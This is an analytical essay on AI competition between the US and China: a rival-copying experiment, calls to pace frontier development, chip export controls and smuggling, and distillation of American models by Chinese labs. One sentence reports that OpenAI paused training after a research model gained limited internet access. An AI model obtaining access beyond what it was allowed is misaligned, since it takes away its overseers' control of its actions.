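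The two people in each pair played rival companies. In every round, each chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's previous moves and positions. A race lasted at least five rounds, and every round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who finished level shared the prize. Players also earned a small payoff each round. If both chose Safe, they got 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6.

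Unsafe moves carried the risk of a setback, in which a player who won or tied lost everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of that player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules strongly reward getting slightly ahead. If both players always choose Safe in a nine-round race, each earns 59 points. If one player chooses Unsafe once and the other always chooses Safe, the player who chose Unsafe wins outright and can expect about 99 points, even when the maximum risk is 90%.

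The hypotheses the researchers registered in advance failed. People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%. They chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, compared with 64% in the 10% group, which the researchers added later. Appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict who would choose Unsafe either.

The findings about rivals come from later exploratory analyses. The most robust predictor of a player's move was the rival's previous move. When a player had just chosen Safe and the race was about level, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by almost 1.9, which would turn a 50% chance into about 65%. The effect was smaller in a model that the researchers had planned in advance, which lets each pair have its own general level of risk-taking, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057;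 the usual cutoff is 0.05).

The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. The difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

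This game is weak evidence of how states would behave. The players were strangers competing for a few pounds, and they couldn't negotiate or inspect each other's work. A setback hurt only a player who won or tied, while an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that the results are associations and don't isolate the effect of one move on the next.

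The game does provide some evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking and its caution without any hostile aim. This suggests that the response ratio k can be above zero for both speeding up and slowing down. The evidence doesn't show whether k can be greater than 1, because a player who copies an Unsafe move only matches the rival's speed.

### Who followed the calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. On September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic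 committed to the first step unilaterally.

The heads of two rival companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, made similar calls the same weekend, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that Altman suggested the two presidents could win a Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

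Examples of a company slowing down because another did are harder to find. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, but its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) attributes the pause to a research model gaining limited internet access. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dated September 29, did more to increase oversight than to slow development. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Such checks could make a later slowdown easier to verify. That matters because, according to a security specialist interviewed in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, slowing down works only if each side believes the other will too.

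Rivals also had little restraint to copy. In September, Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and it did not announce a delay to its next large training run until November 30. Less than a week later, nobody could know whether competitors would also delay theirs.

The American government refused to slow down. President Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins" and argued that a slowdown would let China catch up. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also put staying ahead of China first. The Chinese experts in the article saw little difference between Amodei and these opponents of a slowdown, since both wanted to contain China and keep the American lead.

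Other Chinese responses were less uniform. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026), written with Matt Sheehan for the Carnegie Endowment, found scepticism but not outright rejection in China's technology and policy circles, much like the reaction in the United States. *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026) reports ambassador Xie Feng saying that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" rather than engage in an arms race. But *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that government adviser Gao Wen, speaking at a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that would hinder it.

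The US and Chinese governments started to talk about AI, but neither promised to slow down. During Xi's visit to the United States in September, they held a first AI dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump gave no details, and that China, in its own account, spoke of keeping AI under human control.

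### When the follower stops

The follower can also widen the lead by holding back. If it stops for three months while the leader continues at 2 points a month, a lead of 8 points, or four months, grows to 14 points, or seven months. The leader then has more time for safety, provided it knows the follower has stopped.

During the Second World War, American and British scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and this fear helped to launch the Manhattan Project. Germany had given up on a full-scale bomb programme by the middle of 1942, which made the American lead much larger, but the United States found firm evidence of this only in late 1944. Even then it continued the project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left then because the original reason for the work had gone, but almost nobody else did.

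A follower that stops alone thus risks falling further behind without calming the leader. It has good reason to demand something in return.

### Does a large lead make a deal more likely?

Anthropic argues that prospects for useful talks with China are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". In a close race, companies feel pressure to release models quickly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A large lead relieves that pressure and gives the leader more influence over safety elsewhere. Bauschard recounts Amodei's view that democracies acting alone can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects.

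Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not sign a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China, and should use that threat to obtain a deal that binds both sides.

In both arguments, American strength is useful in bargaining, but they differ on what the United States should keep afterwards. Anthropic hopes to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and Amodei wants talks with China while "holding the line on export controls". If Salib is right, China would refuse a deal on those terms.

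History gives Salib some support. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. The two countries signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons in 1972, after the Soviets had caught up. Chinese officials may draw a harsher lesson from the period. A columnist in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recalled telling a counterpart in Beijing that, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the two superpowers took more than a decade to work towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

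But followers have sometimes accepted second place for a while. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to have three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. In return, Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific. Japan accepted this inferior position for more than a decade, then gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

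The form of a deal can matter as much as the lead at the time of signing. If both sides agree to gain only 1 point a month, an 8-point gap remains for as long as the deal lasts. If they instead agree on a ceiling that neither may pass, a follower gaining 2 points a month closes the gap four months after the leader reaches the ceiling. A follower should find the ceiling much more attractive, but the leader would be giving up the lead that helped bring about the deal.

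Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes that the United States move first by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious. It would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead could provide, so the United States would have to win China's cooperation before its lead ran out.

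Such a pause might at least be more persuasive than the September calls, which Chinese critics saw as an attempt to preserve the American lead. They would find it harder to say that about a pause that was visibly shrinking the lead.

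## How much do export controls lengthen a lead?

A leader can also widen its lead by slowing the follower down. The United States does this mainly with export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods to certain buyers. The controls affect the American lead over China, but they don't help Anthropic stay ahead of OpenAI, since both companies can buy the same chips.

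### What the rules restrict

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In December 2024, it also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip's processor. China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so its chipmakers rely on older deep ultraviolet machines. According to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a study by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, most Chinese buyers could still get some machines good enough to make AI chips.

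American regulators rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200, from 2024, scores about 15,800, almost ten times the level at which sales to China need a licence. The newer B300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, scores about 60,000.

US policy on selling particular chips to China has changed repeatedly. In 2025 the US government approved limited sales of the H20, a weakened chip designed for China, and Chinese regulators then barred domestic companies from buying it. That autumn President Trump decided not to allow sales of the B30A, which is roughly half a B300. In December he agreed to sales of the H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026).

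The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect in January. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had presumed that it would refuse licences to export such chips to China. It now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000, a limit that the H200 meets and the B30A does not. The seller must show that American customers won't have to wait for their orders. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half its shipments to American customers.

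In November 2026 the government tightened the rules again, this time on chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. Blackwell chips remain off limits to China.

### From fewer chips to a longer lag

A country short of chips may still be able to train one very large model if its government gathers its chips in one place. The Institute estimates that China would add the equivalent of about 443,000 B300s in 2026, counting both smuggled and domestically made chips. That is roughly six times the computing power that Colossus, the American company xAI's cluster, had in June 2025.

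Export controls do most of their damage by limiting what a lab can do besides its big training runs. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research, rather than for training or running its public models. A lab with fewer chips tests fewer ideas, so it finds fewer improvements to put into its next big run. It can also serve fewer customers, so it has less revenue to spend on chips. The lag should therefore grow over several rounds of research and investment.

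Controls also work slowly because they restrict new chips, not the ones labs already have. A Chinese lab that stocked up before a ban can keep using its stock for years. The Institute found that developers had typically trained frontier models on each generation of chips for about four years.

### Projections for 2026

In October 2025 the Institute estimated how much computing power each country would add during 2026. It assumed that American companies would design and sell 6.89 million B300-equivalents, with three quarters going to the United States and the rest to its partners. China would make 167,000. If no American chips reached China, the United States would add 5.17 million, 31 times as many as China.

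For smuggling, the Institute took an estimate that 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, worked out that this was about 4% of American production, and assumed the same share for 2026. That adds 276,000 B300-equivalents to China's total and cuts the ratio to under 12 to 1. Astral Codex Ten rounded this to 10 to 1.

| American policy in 2026 | US-to-China ratio if chipmakers can expand supply | Ratio if they cannot |
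|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | 31 | 31 |
| Ban, with smuggling | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| All US chip companies sell heavily to China | 1.6 | China ahead, 1.1 to 1 |

The last three rows assume sales of the B30A. When supply cannot expand, every chip sold to China is one that an American or allied customer doesn't get. The column that assumes fixed supply looks more realistic. In a later analysis, the Institute for Progress quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, predicting that the company would sell at least $1 trillion of its newest chips through 2027 and still be "short".

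The 31-to-1 ratio is fragile because its denominator, Chinese production, is small and uncertain. Forecasts of that production ranged from about 93,000 to 240,000 B300-equivalents, which would put the ratio between 56-to-1 and 22-to-1. Including smuggled chips narrows the range to between 14-to-1 and 10-to-1, although that result depends on the smuggling estimate.

Labs train on all the chips they have, so one year's additions change the overall balance less than the table suggests. The Institute put the American advantage in existing AI supercomputers at about 5 to 1 in late 2025. Suppose the American stock grew 2.3-fold in 2026, the rate the Institute assumed for Nvidia chips. By the end of the year, the ratio would be 9.5 to 1 under a perfect ban, a little over 7 to 1 with smuggling, and about 3 to 1 if China bought 45% of Nvidia's planned output.

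By Astral Codex Ten's estimate, ten times the compute is worth one to two years of lead. At that rate, a perfect ban, with a compute ratio of 9.5 to 1, would lengthen the lead by six to twelve months compared with liberal sales, with a ratio of 3 to 1. But if compute alone explained the four-month lag of 2026, when the ratio was between 7 and 9 to 1, a tenfold advantage would be worth less than five months, and the ban would add about two. Where the effect falls in this range depends heavily on how much followers can learn from the leader's models.

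### What happened instead

The United States chose to sell the H200, so the closest forecast is the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). It estimates that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would add 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce that advantage to between 7 to 1 and barely above 1 to 1, depending on Chinese demand and on how fully American labs exploited the newest chips. The study also found that a Chinese lab could use H200s to match an American training cluster for about 50% more money, so limiting the quality of each chip achieves little without also limiting the quantity.

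Washington approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips in six months, according to a House committee's count that Reuters reported in November. The head of the Commerce Department bureau that handles the approvals had pressed staff to speed them up for H200s, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

But Beijing restricted imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November, pending Chinese permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

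Measured by TPP, those 600,000 chips equal about 158,000 B300s, nearly as much as the Institute expected all Chinese chipmakers to produce in 2026. Adding them to the Institute's smuggling scenario would reduce the American advantage in new compute from 11.7 to 1 to about 8.6 to 1. Nvidia no longer has the chips, and American rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Beijing could probably reduce the advantage by changing its policy.

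The Institute had expected Chinese restrictions on American chips to be brief or narrow, because it thought Beijing would not want to fall further behind. So far, Beijing has accepted a shortage of compute to protect its own chipmakers. The United States loosened its export controls in 2026, but China's own restrictions made the outcome closer to a ban than to free sales.

### Smuggling and rented chips

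According to the Institute's figures, China gets more computing power from smuggling than from its own factories. Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang admitted to senators on December 3 that smugglers were getting Nvidia-powered computers into China. Anthropic's policy paper cites a case in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

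Smuggling is hard to prove even when a company is under suspicion. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, smuggled chips, but Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments. Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating. Astral Codex Ten put the bureau's annual spending on chip enforcement at about $50 million, which is small by the industry's standards.

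Chinese companies can also legally rent chips abroad. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their leading models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Export law covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the bill stalled in the Senate.

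The administration acted through regulation instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of smuggling.

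The BIS rule on remote GPU access sets a threshold of 12 million TPP (total processing performance), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s or 200 B300s, while the biggest training runs use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. BIS adds together data centres that are linked to work as one, which makes it harder to split a training run to stay under the threshold. A company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power at many separate sites, which would be awkward for training a giant model but workable for experiments or serving customers.

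The rule has not had time to affect the lead. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, and the bureau will judge applications case by case. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies run. ByteDance, for example, runs such systems and also trains frontier models, so officials will have to check what it uses its rented chips for.

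### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes two scenarios for 2028 and attributes almost all of the difference between them to American policy. In the first, the United States stops smuggling and offshore access, tightens controls on chipmaking equipment and curbs distillation. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. In the second, the United States leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

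The second scenario resembles the present. For the first, Anthropic cites a study in which tighter rules would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Astral Codex Ten's method of converting compute advantages into months of lead would put an 11-to-1 advantage at 12 to 25 months. But that method predicts more than twice the lead measured in 2026, so closing the chip loopholes might add only a few weeks unless Washington also stopped Chinese labs from learning from American models.

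The scenarios also give China nearly the same strategy in both futures. Chinese labs use whatever chips and models they can get, and Beijing neither retaliates against tighter controls nor restricts imports itself. Its handling of the H200 a few months later shows that the scenarios leave out much of China's strategy.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first scenario beyond keeping Chinese competitors weak. When chipmakers can't expand supply, Anthropic can buy chips that would otherwise go to China. Nvidia has the opposite interest, and Huang lobbied for months to sell the H200 to China. Because both companies have a great deal of money at stake, independent estimates of chip production are especially useful.

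### Can Chinese chips fill the gap?

Those estimates mostly suggest that the controls will work for the next few years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projected that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. It generously assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's percentage falls even though it makes twice as many chips, because Nvidia is both expanding production and improving each chip.

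Epoch AI is more pessimistic about Huawei, mainly because of memory. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026. That gap should shrink to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows, but Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplied together, the 2028 gaps mean Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China produced, it would reach about 11%.

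*Escape Velocity*, from the technology consultancy Futurum, gives a more favourable view of China's position. It argues that Chinese memory is one product generation behind and has a chance to catch up around 2028. This is compatible with Epoch's forecast, because a company can make a fairly modern product but far too little of it.

Huawei's success at home can be misleading for the same reason. China could become almost self-sufficient in AI chips and remain far behind in compute. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*, which relays a *Financial Times* report, puts Huawei's expected share of the Chinese market in 2026 at 60%. It also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Chinese suppliers will provide 86% of a $67 billion market in 2030. But that whole market would be less than half the size of Nvidia's projected data-centre chip revenue for the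 financial year that ended in January 2026.

### Doing more with less

Some critics argue that a shortage of compute makes Chinese engineers more inventive. Astral Codex Ten replies that Chinese and American researchers were already looking for efficiency gains as hard as they could, and that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones. Anthropic adds that labs need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods.

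The short measured lag is a problem for this reply. Chinese labs may have kept the lag short through ingenuity, distillation or uncounted chips, and the available figures can't separate these explanations. If the main cause is distillation, the labs would have done it without the controls too, and the critics' argument fails.

Research on earlier restrictions has found mixed effects. In a 2024 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Matteo Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers hit by export controls cut ties with Chinese customers and lost about $130 billion in market value. Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei studied the wider separation of American and Chinese technology. They found that Chinese patents increased in fields that separated more, but Chinese firms in those fields became less productive and less valuable. An increase in Chinese patents is therefore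 poor evidence that controls have failed.

The clearest case of a target adapting followed China's 2010 restrictions on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Laura Alfaro and colleagues (2025) found that industries outside China that depended on rare earths then innovated more and increased their exports. None of these studies covers AI labs, and finding a way to use less of a metal may be much easier than replacing an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine.

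### Retaliation

China can also restrict exports that the United States needs. In December 2024, a day after Washington limited sales of HBM, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In 2025 it began requiring licences to export several rare earths, and in October it announced much broader controls. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, Beijing suspended the October measures for a year. In turn, Washington suspended a rule that would have extended its controls to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms, so retaliation gained China some relief.

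Retaliation would probably do little direct damage to the American lead unless a shortage shut down chip production. If it cut American compute by 10%, the lead would shrink by two to five weeks, using Astral Codex Ten's conversion from compute to time. The larger risk is that a president who needs rare earths for cars and weapons might trade away chip controls to get them.

In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict deploying certain Chinese models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. It exempts technology already public. Since American labs are ahead, they would lose less from such rules than Chinese labs lose from the chip controls, although American companies that build products on Chinese models could suffer.

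### A few years or a decade

The case for controls is strongest for the next two or three years. In that time China can't build the factories it lacks, and estimates of its chip output through 2028 are low even on generous assumptions.

Over a decade, the controls could shorten the lead by pushing China to build its chip industry faster than it otherwise would have. Huawei's experience gives an idea of the timescale. The United States cut Huawei off from advanced Taiwanese chip factories in 2020, and the company's phone business collapsed. Three years later, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China.

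AI chips will take longer because Huawei has to produce them in enormous numbers. Suppose its output is 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. If that percentage then doubled every year, Huawei would reach half of Nvidia's output in about 2034. If it grew by 50% a year, Huawei would get there in about 2038. By the Council's figures, the percentage is currently falling.

The Institute argues that selling chips to China wouldn't slow the country's effort to build its own chip industry, since Beijing can subsidise Huawei and reserve customers for it whatever Washington allows. The H200s in Hong Kong support that view. Beijing had the chance to buy better chips than China can make, and held most of them back to protect its own industry. But it did so after four years of American controls had shown how risky it was to depend on American suppliers, so we can't tell from its behaviour in 2026 what it would have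 done without the controls.

For the long run, the Institute advises concentrating on chipmaking machines. It cites an analyst who thinks China is unlikely to make competitive deep ultraviolet machines within ten years. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market, sold its first immersion model in 2003, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC only began making 7-nanometre chips with ASML's much-improved later models in 2018. Banning chip sales becomes less effective as Chinese factories expand, and banning machine sales slows that expansion, so a planner who expects the critical period in the mid-2030s should care more about restricting the machines than the H200.

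## How much of the follower's progress comes from the leader?

Chinese labs are closer to the frontier than their shortage of chips would suggest. One likely reason is spillover, the progress a follower makes because the leader made it first. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) split Chinese AI capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. They think anyone planning a slowdown should worry less about the present gap than about how it would change if American companies slowed down.

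The more a follower relies on learning from the leader, the more it slows down after the leader stops, because it runs out of things to learn. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published shortly after the open letter of July 2026, argues that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

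### How progress spreads

Some spillover comes from published research. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and every major lab has built on it since. The leading companies now publish much less about their methods, but their researchers still change jobs and take what they know with them.

A public product helps rivals even if its maker explains nothing, because it shows that something is possible. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI notes that several other labs had reasoning models within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But imitation takes time, and the leader keeps moving ahead in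 the meantime. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day it appeared might need three months to train a model with it.

Distillation transfers skills more directly, since the follower trains its model on answers from the leader's model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) gives an example from a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reported by Reuters. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba. They needed to query o1 only once for each answer and could then reuse it as often as they liked.

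A follower can also steal the leader's algorithms or model weights. Stolen algorithms, the methods for building and training models, save it research, but it still needs the compute to apply them. Stolen weights give it the leader's model immediately, but it needs chips to run the model and has to do its own work to build a better one.

Followers' work helps leaders as well. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, reported that the American maker of Cursor, a popular coding tool, had based its latest product on a model from Moonshot. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, described other prominent American developers building on Chinese open models. Epoch AI doubts that copied ideas do much to close a tenfold compute gap, partly because the labs with more compute can copy too. Distillation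 helps followers more than leaders, since a leader usually gains little from a weaker model's answers.

### What companies and governments reported in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of holding over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The labs concentrated on Claude's strongest skills, such as coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the lab redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

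According to Defense One (2026), OpenAI wrote to a House committee the same month, saying it had evidence of continuing attempts by DeepSeek to distil American models, "including through new, obfuscated methods". *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Washington think tank SCSP, reports a later, larger case in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, about 640,000 a day, to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

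On April 23 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. His memo named no companies. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. AsiaOne reports that when American officials raised the subject at meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property.

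The figures come from companies with an interest in the result, and they count attempts to collect data, which may have helped the labs a lot or a little. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) favours sanctions against the labs but acknowledges that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any of them. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April would require the government to investigate.

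### How much of the capability is borrowed?

The labs could have collected enough data for it to matter. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025.

How much a distilled model learns depends on its size and the skill being taught. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, compared with 97.3% for R1, and 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5%. A distilled model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% in mathematics but 33.8% in science.

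Estimates of the overall effect are much rougher. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

In Stanford FSI's interview *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic said that American models were six to nine months ahead, and that the lead could be around 18 months without distillation. By these estimates, distillation could be shortening the Chinese labs' lag by 9 to 12 months.

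Epoch AI tentatively thinks that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller, which leads to a similar figure. If distillation triples a lab's effective compute, it is worth six to eleven months by Astral Codex Ten's conversion. It would also shorten the American lead predicted by that conversion from a year or more to between six and eleven months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. So distillation could explain most of the mismatch between the chip gap and the measured lead, though it isn't the only possible explanation.

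SCSP reads Epoch's index as showing that the gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 points when R1 came out, then widened to 9 points by November 2025. But it warns that benchmark scores can't separate Chinese labs' own progress from what they gained by distillation, so the timing of the catch-up doesn't show how much of it came from the leader.

If Chinese models owed their scores largely to copying, they might do worse on unfamiliar tasks. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese article on why American models have pulled ahead again, offers some evidence of this. In late October the testing company Artificial Analysis added private questions, research tasks and realistic software engineering to its Intelligence Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth on the old version to twelfth on the new one, with 47 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 65. But Kimi may be weaker at long, difficult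 tasks whatever its training data.

According to the White House memo, distilled models don't match the full performance of the original. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) replied that this was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1.

### What Chinese labs do themselves

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a June 2026 essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that losing access to American models would not hamper Chinese labs much. According to the essay, distilled data mostly gives a model a good start. The large gains come later, from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks that a program can check and learns from its own successes. The essay argues that the hard parts of that stage are building varied tasks and preventing the model from cheating on them, and that another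 company's answers don't help with either.

DeepSeek has shown that a reasoning model doesn't need examples of reasoning to start from. Its paper on R1 described training one by reinforcement learning alone. The method worked, though it was less efficient and the model behaved a little oddly. This isn't perfect evidence of independence from the leader, because the underlying model had learned from web text, which probably included some output from American chatbots. Chinese labs could also pay experts to write out solutions, as American labs do. According to the essay, they probably prefer distillation because it is cheaper and less trouble.

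DeepSeek has also contributed methods that other labs use. Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs to handle long texts, and group relative policy optimisation reduces the computing resources needed for reinforcement learning. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, according to Epoch AI. Labs that could get everything they needed by copying would have little reason to run so many experiments.

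Epoch still thinks that labs with more compute are more likely to find the next big method, since they can test more ideas and pay more for researchers. The evidence is consistent with a follower that would keep progressing without the leader, but more slowly. Planners would most like to know how much more slowly, but nobody has measured it.

### Openness and hoarding

If spillover keeps followers close, a leader might lengthen its lead by sharing less. In the 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Nick Bostrom expected openness to do more good than harm in the short term, because useful technology would spread faster. As very advanced AI approached, however, openness about methods and code would tend to keep developers close together, and a developer that stopped to add a slow or costly safety measure would be more likely to be overtaken. Sharing safety techniques,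 by contrast, would help whoever built the system.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, imagined projects that discover ideas and choose whether to publish or hoard them. Every project can use the published ideas, but only the leader can use the ones it has hoarded. The leader can therefore pull away from its rivals even if together they discover more ideas than it does. Kokotajlo thought an AI company could keep secrets better than Britain did in the Industrial Revolution, when the country tried and failed to stop its inventions from leaving.

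Kokotajlo later explained a mistake in this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). The mistake was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower finds 30 a month. The leader is then three months ahead. If AI makes everyone's research ten times faster, the same 90 ideas give a lead of only nine days, and the leader needs 900 to stay three months ahead.

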